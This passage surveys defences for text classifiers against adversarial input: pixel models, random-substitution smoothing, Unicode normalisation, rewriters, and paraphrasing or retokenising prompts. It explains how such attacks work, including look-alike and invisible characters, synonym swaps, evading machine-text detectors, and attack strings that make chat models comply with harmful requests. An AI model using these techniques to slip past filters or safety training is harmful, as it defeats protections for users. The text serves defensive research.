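A pixel-based language model draws the text as an image, cuts the image into patches and processes the patches instead of tokens. Many fonts draw the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" identically, so replacing one with the other does not change the image, and E(x′) = E(x) holds exactly. Most look-alikes differ slightly, so replacing them changes the image slightly. *MIXAR* (2026) replaced letters at random with similar-looking ones, each with a probability of 10%, in two tests of text generation. Pixel-based models kept 54 to 83% of their original accuracy, while models with tokenizers kept 26 to 56%.

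For ordinary typos, the image changes a little in one place, while a tokenizer may break the word into several unfamiliar pieces. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, compared BERT with PIXEL, a pixel-based model that learned from similar English texts. At the highest typo rate, 40%, BERT's inputs grew almost 30% longer and PIXEL's stayed about the same length. Both models had trained on 24,000 unaltered examples per task. RoBERTa is a later model of BERT's type with more extensive pretraining. Accuracies are in per cent:

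| Model | SST-2, no typos | SST-2, 40% typos | MNLI, no typos | MNLI, 40% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3 | 73.5 | 76.2 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa | 93.9 | 86.1 | 83.2 | 67.2 |
| PIXEL | 85.5 | 82.6 | 62.2 | 57.8 |

PIXEL lost far less accuracy than BERT, but it started so much lower that it overtook BERT only on film reviews. On both tasks, RoBERTa was the most accurate of the three in every column, even with the most typos. PIXEL was also difficult to train. Raising the learning rate from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ cut its successful MNLI runs from nine in ten to none, while all of BERT's runs succeeded at both settings.

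An image also preserves the order of the letters, which the semi-character recogniser deliberately discards. *See the Text* (2025) tested a model with three billion parameters on unscrambling 3,200 words. The model solved 10.9% when it received the words as text and 12.5% after it was adapted to read them as images, a difference hardly larger than chance could produce. Most pixel-based models cut one long image into patches of fixed size, so an inserted letter can move everything after it across the patch boundaries. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) tries to remove this limitation with a renderer that adapts to the text.

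### What each encoder needs, and what it does with context

None of these encoders needs labels for the classification task itself, but they differ widely in what else they require.

| Encoder | What it needs | How it uses context |
|---|---|---|
| Word recogniser | unlabelled text like that of the task, and a program that makes typos | neighbouring words help to choose the output word |
| BITE | a tagger trained on hand-tagged text, and a dictionary of base forms | neighbouring words help to choose the tag |
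| Sounds | a phonemizer for the language, and extra or altered layers in the classifier | the classifier combines the sounds with the full text |
| Images | a model pretrained on rendered text | the encoder uses none, and the model reads all the patches |

The recogniser is the easiest to adapt, since a developer can produce as much training data as needed by corrupting text. It also depends the most on the developer anticipating the attack, because it is trained on particular kinds of typo. BITE needs no artificial errors, but its tagger requires annotated text, which is scarce for many languages and dialects. The recogniser can be added to a classifier that is already trained, whereas BITE introduces symbols that the classifier has to learn. BITE also lengthens the text, though English text less than doubles in length.

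Context helps the recogniser to choose between "pace" and "place", which a table like RobEn's cannot do. However, a typo in one word can then change the output for a neighbouring word that the attacker did not change, and the same is true of BITE's tagger. As with FiRo, this makes exact robust accuracy much harder to compute than with RobEn.

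## Random substitution in place of a fixed code

*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) introduces Random Substitution Encoding (RSE), which swaps some of a text's words for random synonyms every time the text reaches the classifier, both in training and in use. RSE can therefore encode the same text differently each time, so the proof about identical encodings does not apply to it.

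### Training on the neighbours of a text

To encode a text, RSE takes three steps:

1. Draw a substitution rate at random between a lower and an upper limit.
2. Choose that share of the text's words at random.
3. Replace each chosen word with a random synonym.

Training repeats these steps for every text in every epoch (one pass through the training data) and keeps the original label. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

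− Σᵢ rand log P(yᵢ | xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), with ‖δᵢ‖ < ε

Here δᵢ stands for the substitutions in text xᵢ, ε limits their extent, and "rand" means one random draw. Adversarial training would instead search for the most damaging δᵢ, which is slow. A random draw takes almost no computation and doesn't change the number of training texts per epoch.

Over 20 epochs, a classifier behind RSE trains on up to 20 versions of each review, whereas SEM gives it the same encoded string every time. Wang and Wang argue that this matters when SEM's clusters don't cover a swap, because the classifier then receives a string unlike those it trained on and has not learned to keep the label. RSE is meant to make the classifier reliable in the whole neighbourhood of a text. But it will usually encode two variants of a text differently, and it may encode the same text differently if it is submitted twice.

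Wang and Wang tested RSE on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with PWWS as the attack.

| Dataset and classifier | Standard, undefended | Standard, RSE | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, RSE | Attacked, SEM (cited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 88.8 | 87.0 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 82.2 | 77.3 |
| IMDB, Bi-LSTM | 89.5 | 86.5 | 27.3 | 28.1 | 79.3 | 76.1 |
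| IMDB, CNN | 87.6 | 87.8 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 81.2 | 71.1 |
| AG's News, LSTM | 90.5 | 92.9 | 63.0 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 85.0 |
| AG's News, Bi-LSTM | 96.4 | 94.1 | 70.4 | 78.0 | 88.3 | 81.1 |
| AG's News, CNN | 95.9 | 94.8 | 67.5 | 77.1 | 89.9 | 67.6 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 72.5 | 72.1 | 29.1 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 54.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers, Bi-LSTM | 73.2 | 71.8 | 26.3 | 39.2 | 64.6 | 57.2 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 71.2 | 70.1 | 28.8 | 26.8 | 62.6 | 52.6 |

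RSE lowered standard accuracy by at most three points, and the attack lowered accuracy by another five to nine. The adversarial training was the same weak 10% version as in the SEM paper.

The table doesn't settle which encoder is better, because the last column is not a like-for-like comparison. SEM's code was not available, so Wang and Wang copied the figures from the SEM paper. Their version of PWWS seems to have been weaker, because it left an undefended Bi-LSTM with 27.3% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 1.8% in the SEM paper. The copied figures also come from the earlier version of that paper. RSE's largest lead over SEM is 22 points, for the CNN on AG's News, but SEM's accuracy in that setting under a different attack was 16 points higher in the later version.

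### How a vote over random substitutions gives a guarantee

RSE makes one random draw per prediction, whereas *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes many and outputs the class that the classifier predicts most often. Let p_c(x) be the probability that the classifier g outputs class c after a random substitution in x. The smoothed classifier outputs the class with the highest p_c(x). This technique, called randomised smoothing, came from image classification.

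SAFER gives every word w a pool P(w) of possible substitutes, which includes w. The encoder replaces each word of the text with a random member of its pool, all members being equally likely. An attacker who swaps w for a synonym w′ changes the pool from P(w) to P(w′). If the two pools share most of their members, the swap makes little difference to what g receives. Ye and colleagues measure the smallest overlap that any permitted synonym leaves:

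o(w) = min |P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)|, over all w′ in B(w)

For a text x of L words, let

q = 1 − o(x₁) × … × o(x_L)

The pools of two synonyms have the same size, so any encoding that x and its altered version x′ can both produce is equally likely for both. Together, these shared encodings have a probability of at least 1 − q. Only the remaining draws can change the vote, so

|p_c(x′) − p_c(x)| ≤ q for every class c and every x′ in B(x)

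In the worst case, the correct class y loses q and its strongest rival b gains q. The vote therefore withstands every permitted substitution if

p_y(x) − p_b(x) > 2q

Suppose two words in a film review have an overlap of 0.9 and the others have an overlap of 1. Then q = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the correct class needs a lead of more than 38 points, or 69% of the votes. With six such words it needs 97%. With seven, 2q exceeds 1, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound exists for a method that uses only the vote shares.

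The pools decide how often the certificate succeeds. Synonyms are words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 in counter-fitted GloVe vectors that went through one further adjustment. P(w) contains every word that a chain of synonyms connects to w, up to the K nearest. If the whole chain has no more than K words, all its members have the same pool and their overlap is 1. This resembles RobEn's connected components, except that the words share a distribution of codes instead of a single code. The price is also similar, because a large pool contains words far from the original meaning. These are the results for a CNN on IMDB, in per cent:

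| Pool limit K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 67.5 |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 65.1 |

At K = 100, SAFER certified 81.2%, and Ye and colleagues got 79.7% with Jia and colleagues' interval method, a difference within sampling error for 1,250 reviews. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, SAFER certified 24.9% and the interval method 14.0%. Always giving the same label would certify 20% if the labels were equally common, so neither result is of much use. SAFER's clearest advantage is that it needs only the classifier's outputs, so Ye and colleagues could apply it to BERT, where it certified 87.35% on IMDB even if the attacker could replace every word. Undefended BERT was 20.1% accurate under TextFooler, a greedy synonym attack.

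Certification takes a lot of computation because nobody can compute p_c(x) exactly. Ye and colleagues estimate it from 5,000 random draws per review, each of which needs a run of the classifier, so certifying the 1,250 IMDB reviews took 6.25 million runs. They also allow for sampling error. With two classes and a 1% risk of a false certificate, the observed lead has to exceed 2q by 4.6 percentage points.

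The guarantee applies to the ideal vote over all possible draws. After an attack, the correct class may lead that vote by a very small margin, so a system that samples only a few draws could still get the label wrong.

### Whether the randomness only confuses the search

The search attacks use the classifier's score to judge each replacement. If the encoder draws new random substitutions for each query, the score also changes for reasons unrelated to the replacement. The attack may then fail because these changes mislead its search, even though damaging texts exist and would be easy to find another way.

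*Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) introduces Anomaly Detection with Frequency-Aware Randomization (ADFAR), which adds a detector to BERT to flag texts that have probably been altered. The encoder then replaces 30% of the words in flagged texts, starting with rare words and preferring common synonyms. Bao and colleagues chose a higher replacement rate for use than for training because they wanted "to perplex the heuristic attack mechanism".

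ADFAR raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 16.9% to 66.0% on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, and from 12.4% to 89.2% on IMDB. Standard accuracy hardly changed because the detector lets most unaltered texts skip the substitution, but it also lets some attacked texts skip it. Without the detector, ADFAR's accuracy under attack on MR was 72.8%, but its standard accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

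Evidence on the role of confusion comes from a follow-up by the same group. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, applied random synonym substitution in two ways. In one test, they attacked undefended BERT and applied the substitution once to the finished texts. In the other, they applied it to every query during the attack. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from BERT's own guesses, and DeepWordBug makes typos. The accuracies are for SST-2, in per cent:

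| Attack | Undefended | Substitution in finished texts | Substitution in every query |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 36.2 | 59.6 | 74.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8 | 35.2 | 68.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 19.8 | 68.5 | 63.6 |

An attacker who can query the defended system should do at least as well as one who has never seen it. This held for DeepWordBug, but both synonym attacks did much worse with query access. Someone facing this defence would do better to attack an ordinary copy of BERT and submit the resulting texts to the defended system. The 68.5% under BERT-Attack is weak evidence of robustness, because texts from a simpler attack had already brought the same classifier down to 35.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the defence's success to misleading feedback.

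### Testing a randomised defence fairly

A fair test has to let the attacker average the model's scores over repeated queries. Suppose a swap lowers the mean probability of the correct label from 0.80 to 0.74, while the scores for any one text vary between draws with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the variation follows a bell curve, an attacker who compares one score from before the swap with one from after it will misjudge the swap's effect about 34% of the time. Averaging five draws for each text reduces this to 17%, and averaging 100 makes a mistake very unlikely. In image classification, attacks that optimise such an average, a method called expectation over transformation, have broken many randomised defences.

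Wang and colleagues tried averaging on text with five draws per candidate. Against their full system, which combines random substitution with a detector, TextFooler's averaging version lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 60.1% on MR and from 89.2% to 87.3% on IMDB. They conclude that averaging helps much less with text, partly because an attacker has a limited number of synonyms to try and no gradient to follow. That may be true, but averaging five draws still leaves 45% of the noise. On SST-2, accuracy was 65.8% under the averaging attack, higher than the 59.6% under finished attack texts from undefended BERT in the test without a detector, so the averaging search probably still missed many damaging texts.

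Voting can hide information from an attacker even over many draws. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested BERT with SAFER on AG's News and changed only how the system combined its 100 draws. When the system gave TextFooler the vote shares, accuracy under attack was 78.6%. When it averaged the classifier's raw scores instead, accuracy under attack fell to 31.8%, compared with 19.1% for undefended BERT. Accuracy without an attack was 94.3% either way.

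Li and colleagues explain that nearly all the draws often vote for the same class. A harmful swap may lower the classifier's confidence in every draw without changing a single vote, so the attack detects no progress and moves on from the word, whereas averaged scores would show the drop. The two rules can also give different labels for the same text, so some of the gap could be real robustness. One could test this by submitting the texts that the attack found with averaged scores to the voting system.

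A test should also count repeated submissions. If a system with one draw per prediction labels an altered message correctly 90% of the time, a spammer who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Voting over many draws largely removes this weakness. Wang and Wang's attacks on RSE neither averaged over draws nor resubmitted finished texts, so they did not test for either problem. PWWS replaced about 16% of the words in Yahoo! Answers texts when attacking RSE, compared with 10% for undefended networks. Wang and Wang count this as a sign of robustness, but a search misled by the randomness would also replace more words.

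More recent random defences have the same problem. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) adds noise inside the network instead of changing words. It reports gains of more than 20 points against an attack that uses the model's gradients, but acknowledges that the attack does not specifically exploit the noise distribution and so is not a true test against an attacker with full knowledge. *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (2022) reports that random changes restored the original accuracy against six attacks, and calls for a theoretical explanation.

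SAFER's certificate avoids the problem because its proof does not involve a search. Even if the attacker knows the pools, averages over any number of draws and tries every text in B(x), the ideal vote will still be correct. The 87.35% on IMDB thus shows that random substitution can do more than confuse an attacker.

### When the attacker uses other synonyms

The certificate depends on B(x), and an attacker can use synonyms that aren't on the defender's list. Li and colleagues built the attacker's list from counter-fitted vectors and the defender's from plain GloVe. On AG's News, with averaged scores, SAFER kept 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 46.6% when it used the attacker's list. On IMDB it kept 39.5%, although TextFooler could change only 10% of the words. The IMDB result is consistent with the certified 87.35% because the attack used substitutions outside the certified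 set and the system averaged scores over 16 draws instead of voting over thousands.

Smoothing is still used for large language models because it treats the model as a black box. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts it for this reason and notes that one of its bounds closely resembles SAFER's. *AdaptDel* (2025) smooths by deleting words at random, at an adaptable rate. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) randomises the model's weights as well as the text, to protect against triggers planted during training.

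*CluCERT* is the closest to SAFER because it also takes a vote over random synonym substitutions. It first has a language model cut the text down to its most important words, then makes 1,000 altered copies. With ChatGPT-3.5, the certificates covered changes to an average of 1.58 words of the shortened text in SST-2 and 3.51 in AG's News. If an attacker changes a word in the original text, the language model may keep different words, and the certificates do not cover that.

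The proof also has a weak point in its assumption that two texts with the same visible words give the same result once the encoder has filled the gaps. This holds if the replacements don't depend on the removed words. But *CluCERT* draws each replacement from the synonyms of the removed word, so an attacker who changes that word can also change what fills the gap.

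## Normalising and rewriting text before subword and large language models

Tables like RobEn's work on whole words, but BERT and large language models split words into subwords, so one changed character can alter every piece the model receives. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common way of splitting, starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces, following an ordered list of merges learned from frequent pairs in a large collection of text. Suppose a toy tokenizer has three merges: s + h gives "sh", c + a gives "ca", and "ca" + "sh" gives "cash".

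| Text | Pieces | What could restore "cash" |
|---|---|---|
| cash | cash | – |
| cahs, with two letters swapped | ca, h, s | a word recogniser or a rewriter |
| ｃａｓｈ, in the wide letters used with East Asian text | four single letters | Unicode normalisation (NFKC) |
| cаsh, with a Cyrillic а | c, а, sh | a table of look-alike characters |
| cash, with an invisible character after "ca" | ca, the invisible character, sh | deleting invisible characters |
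| ca sh, with a space | ca, sh | a rewriter |

None of the five altered forms uses the model's vector for "cash", although two of them look the same as the original on screen. A real tokenizer has thousands of merges and produces different pieces, but the mechanism is the same.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026) tested how altering messages affects detectors of smishing (phishing by text message). In each English or Swahili message, they altered the ten tokens that received the most attention inside the model. Look-alikes, invisible characters and misspellings lowered the F1 score of mBERT, a BERT model for 104 languages, from 94.3 to 80.0, while changes to spacing and punctuation lowered it to 63.9. XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual model, fell from 95.7 to 73.4 and 62.1 respectively. The test set had only about 71 malicious messages,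 so the differences between the two models mean little, but the spacing and punctuation changes clearly did more damage to both. Some of the added spaces were inside words, so collapsing double spaces can't remove them.

### Unicode's normal forms

Unicode, the standard behind most digital text, gives each character a number called a code point. Some characters can be written in more than one way. Ç, for example, has its own code point but can also be written as C followed by a combining cedilla. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalents, such as the two versions of Ç, should always look and behave alike. Compatibility equivalents are the same character in another style or shape, such as wide letters, superscripts, circled digits and no-break spaces.

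A program normalises text in up to three steps:

1. Break each character into its components, and repeat until nothing can be broken down further.
2. Put accents and other combining marks in a fixed order.
3. Recombine letters and marks into single characters where possible.

NFD and NFKD stop after the second step, while NFC and NFKC include the third. The K stands for compatibility. NFKD and NFKC also break down compatibility equivalents, which NFD and NFC preserve.

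Two strings have the same NFKC form exactly when they are compatibility equivalents. This relation is transitive, so normalisation avoids the chains that complicate clustering synonyms and typos. If an attacker can only replace strings with their compatibility equivalents, the encoding never changes.

Normalisation leaves plain ASCII text (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation) unchanged. A developer can therefore put it in front of a trained classifier without affecting any prediction on such text. For the same reason, it can't undo an ordinary typo or a synonym substitution.

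NFC is safe for almost any text, but NFKC removes distinctions that may matter. It turns "i⁹" into "i9", and also "10⁶" into "106". The Unicode Consortium warns that the K forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for scanned books, stores its text in NFC and uses NFKC only internally, to find duplicate passages. A classifier can also use NFKC internally, since nobody has to read the encoder's output. *Data interference* (2025), on text collections for linguistic research, uses NFKC and suggests keeping the lost information as metadata. Passing that metadata to the classifier would preserve the distinctions NFKC removes, but it would also let the attacker's changes through.

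A program should normalise text as its last step, because two normalised strings may no longer be in normal form once joined, for example if the second begins with a combining accent. A system that inserts a user's message into a longer prompt therefore has to normalise the finished prompt.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

No normal form merges the Latin a with the Cyrillic а, because Unicode treats them as different letters. *Stringalign* (2026), a tool for checking automatic transcriptions, therefore leaves the treatment of such pairs to the user's judgement. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) offers a separate list of confusable characters. A program converts the text to NFD, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with the representative of its group, and applies NFD again. The result is called a skeleton, and two strings count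 as confusable if they have the same skeleton. (Text written from right to left needs an extra step to put it in display order.)

Visual similarity is not transitive, unlike Unicode's formal equivalences. The list of lookalike characters treats it as transitive because comparing every pair would take much more computation and better data. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that this makes some matches too broad. The digit 1 is mapped to the letter l, so a price of 11 becomes "ll" even in unaltered text.

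The Consortium designed skeletons for comparing names, such as web addresses. The groups can change between versions of Unicode, so a classifier trained on skeletons needs the version of the list it was trained with. The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts 31 characters on which the list conflicts with NFKC, so the order in which a program applies the two can affect the result.

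The list does more harm to languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. It replaces the Cyrillic с and а with Latin letters but keeps Cyrillic letters that have no Latin lookalike, so many Russian words become mixtures of two alphabets that a multilingual model will rarely have seen in training. A developer can limit the damage by applying the list only to words that already mix alphabets, but "ѕсоре", written entirely in Cyrillic letters, would then reach the classifier unchanged.

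Deleting invisible characters is mostly harmless in English, but other languages need some of them. Persian uses a zero-width non-joiner to keep neighbouring letters apart, and without it a word for "a letter" becomes "names of". Deleting a zero-width joiner from the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka garbles its first letters. Unicode's rules for names can allow joiners only where they affect how letters connect, and an encoder could do the same. Thai, Khmer and Burmese have no visible spaces between words and can mark possible line breaks with a zero-width space. *Institutional Books* deletes these spaces anyway, because scanning software inserts them inconsistently.

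The number of ways to disguise a text also depends on its script. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the same characters as a way to hide watermarks, and calculated how many bits each character of ordinary text can carry. They calculated 7.09 bits for English, which corresponds to an average of about 136 forms per character, and 2.14 bits for Khmer, which corresponds to about four. At the English average, ten characters would have about 2 × 10²¹ variants, although many of the forms are visibly different, like the wide letters.

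Combining skeletons with compatibility and whitespace folding erased the watermark in all 40 language varieties that Nemecek and colleagues tested, leaving an attacker with none of these variants. When only the substitutes that a check for mixed alphabets would flag were excluded, languages in the Latin script kept 93 to 95% of the bits that substitution can carry, because most of their variants are compatibility forms.

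### Tests of normalisation in front of finished detectors

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured how much simple cleaning restores detection of machine-written text. They altered human and machine-written texts and ran nine detectors on them, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. The cleaning program deleted zero-width characters, replaced look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, collapsed repeated spaces and applied NFKC. The detectors and thresholds stayed the same.

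Cleaning restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters byte for byte, and every detector returned to its original performance. One detector had flagged 98.5% of human texts containing these characters as machine-written, but flagged only 1.0% after cleaning. Detection of machine-written text returned to 86–104% of its original rate for texts with look-alike characters, and to 90–100% for texts with extra spaces between words.

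Unicode's full list of look-alikes worked worse than the table of 47 pairs, although it removed more of the substituted characters (98.0% compared with 61.8%). It did not restore detection, and it increased false alarms on unaltered human texts for four of the nine detectors, while the short table increased them for none. The full list also changes ordinary characters such as the digit 1, which could explain the false alarms. Texts cleaned with the short table were still almost identical to the originals, so NFKC probably repaired many of the characters that the table missed.

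Cleaning the text had no effect on synonym attacks. Binoculars, a detector that compares the probabilities two language models give to a text, caught 74% of unaltered machine-written texts, but only 30% after an attack replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms. Rules about characters can't be used to identify the original word, because its synonym is also valid text.

### Rewriting as a learned encoder

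A rewriter learns to guess the original wording. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, built one called ATINTER from T5, a language model that turns one text into another. They attacked BERT with TextFooler on the whole training set and kept every intermediate version of each altered text:

x → x̂₁ → x̂₂ → … → x̂ₖ

They then trained the rewriter T to satisfy

T(x̂ᵢ) = x for every i from 1 to k, and T(x) = x

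The intermediate versions matter because each step already lowers the probability of the correct label. The second condition trains the rewriter to leave unaltered text unchanged. If T met both conditions for every permitted alteration, all variants would have the same encoding. In practice, T5 only learns to meet the conditions approximately.

The table gives percentages for BERT, and the two attack columns show the share of attacks that failed. If the attacks targeted only texts that the system had classified correctly, as is usual, accuracy under attack is slightly lower than this share. For the rewriter on SST-2 under TextFooler, it is about 22% rather than 24%. ADFAR is the combination of a detector and random substitution described in the previous section.

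| Dataset | Standard, undefended | Standard, rewriter | TextFooler, undefended | TextFooler, ADFAR | TextFooler, rewriter | DeepWordBug, undefended | DeepWordBug, rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 4.8 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 25.3 |
| MR | 84.2 | 84.3 | 10.7 | 17.5 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 32.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 83.0 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| AG's News | 94.9 | 94.7 | 18.2 | 58.3 | 73.0 | 38.9 | 49.7 |

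The rewriter lowered standard accuracy by at most half a point, far less than RobEn's clusters did. It gave good protection on news, but most attacks on the other three tasks still succeeded. It also helped against DeepWordBug's typos, although it was trained only on synonym swaps. It gained at most 2.5 points against BAE, an attack that takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions.

Gupta and colleagues' figures for ADFAR are much lower than those in the original paper. On MR under TextFooler, they measured 17.5% accuracy, whereas Bao and colleagues reported 66.0%. Gupta and colleagues set no limit on the number of queries, which makes the attack stronger, and the undefended model also did worse in their test. Even so, a gap this large suggests that results for the same defence and named attack are hard to compare between papers.

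A developer can put the rewriter in front of another classifier without retraining either. The rewriter trained on attacks against BERT raised RoBERTa's score on SST-2 from 5.0% to 25.1%. The rewriter transferred less well to other tasks. On AG's News, the rewriter trained on film reviews raised BERT's score to 30.8%, compared with 73.0% for one trained on news. With the same film-review rewriter, BERT scored only 2.8% on MNLI.

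Larger rewriters protected the classifier better. Across five attacks on SST-2, 20.4% of attempts failed on average without a defence. The average rose to 21.9% with a T5 of 60 million parameters, 29.4% with the standard version of 220 million, and 45.9% with three billion. Accuracy on unattacked text stayed between 92.0% and 92.4%. Today's models are far larger, so a rewriter built from one might do better, but it would add more delay. The standard T5 took 95 milliseconds per text. SHIELD, a defence that retrains part of the classifier, took 22, and a table lookup takes almost no time.

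Exact robust accuracy is impractical to compute for a rewriter, unlike for RobEn's table, because the rewriter's output for one word can depend on all the others. A tester would have to run the rewriter on every variant of a sentence. The sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants, which would take about 475 days at 95 milliseconds each.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target the rewriter, but they did not test this. They expect it to be difficult because the attacker sees only the classifier's scores. But those scores were enough for the attacks in the table. TextFooler needed more queries with the rewriter in place (137 per text on SST-2, up from 95), so it was evidently searching for texts that would fool the rewriter and classifier together, and it still succeeded 76% of the time.

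### Paraphrasing and retokenising prompts

Rewriting can also protect a chat model that has been trained to refuse harmful requests. Some attacks add a string of tokens, found by automated search, that makes the model comply. These strings are usually gibberish, so a paraphraser tends to drop them. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to one of three small models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

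| Model | No attack string | Attack string | Attack string, then paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca-7B | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all the effect of the attack string on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little with Alpaca, which complied with most harmful requests even without an attack. On ordinary instructions, paraphrasing reduced answer quality by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. The paraphraser sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewording it.

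Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker can manipulate a paraphraser's output. They had full access to the weights of their paraphraser, Llama-2-7B-chat, and found an input that made it output all ten tokens of an attack string. This would be harder without access to the weights.

Retokenisation keeps the text but changes how the tokenizer splits it. BPE-dropout skips a random share of the merges, so "cash" might reach the model as "ca" and "sh". Like random substitution, it gives one text several encodings rather than mapping several texts to the same encoding. Skipping 40% of the merges reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not reduce it on a third model, Falcon. Without an attack string, it raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna complied with from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models had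 learned to refuse requests only in their usual tokenization, and that training with BPE-dropout might correct this. Answers to ordinary instructions also became somewhat worse.

These experiments used small models from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. *LLM Security* (2025), a survey, still lists paraphrasing and retokenisation among the defences for language models.

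Paraphrasing can also remove the evidence a classifier needs. When Shill and Nandi ran texts through the paraphraser DIPPER, all nine detectors caught fewer machine-written texts. Among detectors based on word probabilities, Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 68% and Lastde's from 41% to 18%. DIPPER also made human texts look more like machine-written ones, and a defence that relied on DIPPER failed. Shill and Nandi contrast this with a 2025 system by Rivera Soto and colleagues, which improved detection with a model trained to undo paraphrasing. The results may differ partly because that model tries to recover the original wording, which these detectors use as evidence, whereas DIPPER rewords the text.

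## What an encoder at the input cannot do

DIPPER made human and machine-written text harder to tell apart because it reworded both. Any encoder can do similar damage, since it works by discarding differences between texts, and a difference that is irrelevant to one task may be evidence for another. Better vectors or better rewriters would reduce part of the loss, but the rest follows from requiring that E(x′) = E(x).

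### Why linked words must share a code

Suppose a designer wants a table π that no permitted swap can get past:

π(w′) = π(w) for every word w and every w′ in B(w)

Now take a chain of words w₀, w₁, …, w_m in which the attacker may swap each word for the next. Applying the condition to every link gives

π(w₀) = π(w₁) = … = π(w_m)

so the two ends of the chain have the same code, however little they have in common. It makes no difference if some links allow a swap in only one direction, because equality holds in both. Conversely, a table that gives each connected group of words its own code meets the condition. These groups are therefore the smallest clusters that block every swap. If a designer splits one of them, at least one permitted swap will change the encoding.

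An attacker might be allowed to swap neighbouring words in the series "passable", "decent", "good", "great" and "magnificent". Few readers would object to any one of the four swaps, but a table that blocks all of them gives "passable" and "magnificent" the same code. Any table must therefore either merge unlike words or leave some swaps between clusters unblocked, a choice that shaped both SEM and RobEn.

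The same choice applies to an encoder that uses context, because the proof also holds for whole texts in place of words. If no permitted change to any text may alter its encoding, then all texts connected by a chain of permitted changes have the same encoding. Context helps only if it also limits which swaps are permitted, because that removes links from the chains.

The same problem appears when training moves word vectors instead of assigning codes. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022), from the group that developed SEM, describes a method that pulls each word's vector towards those of its synonyms and pushes randomly drawn words away, up to a distance α. Of the settings tested, accuracy on unaltered text was lowest at α = 0, where nothing pushes the other words away, and it rose considerably as α increased. The paper's explanation for the low accuracy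 is that words with several meanings connect groups of synonyms, so the vectors of all words that share any meaning are pulled together and the model can't tell the words apart.

Gaps do less harm between rare words, so both SEM and the agglomerative version of RobEn use word frequencies to try to place them between rare words. This can't work everywhere, because some close neighbours, such as "good" and "great", are both common.

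### The most accuracy that a merger leaves

Merging words can lower the accuracy that even a perfect downstream classifier could reach. Let P(z, y) be the share of texts that have the encoding z and the correct label y. The classifier g receives only z, so it gives one label, g(z), to all the texts with that encoding. It is right on a share P(z, g(z)) of all texts and wrong on the others with the same encoding. Adding up over all encodings gives

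accuracy = Σ_z P(z, g(z)) ≤ Σ_z max_y P(z, y)

The two sides are equal when g always outputs the most common label for each encoding. A larger network or more training data can bring g closer to this limit but never past it.

Take reviews that consist of one word, half of them "good" and half "great". Among the "good" reviews, 80% carry four stars and 20% carry five, and among the "great" ones it is the reverse. These are the shares of all reviews:

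| Encoding | Four stars | Five stars | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| great | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| good and great merged | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With separate codes, the best classifier is right on 40% + 40% = 80% of the reviews. With a shared code, it is right on 50%. If the task is only to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and four and five stars both count as positive, every review here has the same label and merging the codes does not lower the best possible accuracy. In general, merging two codes has no effect on it exactly when some label is the most common one for both.

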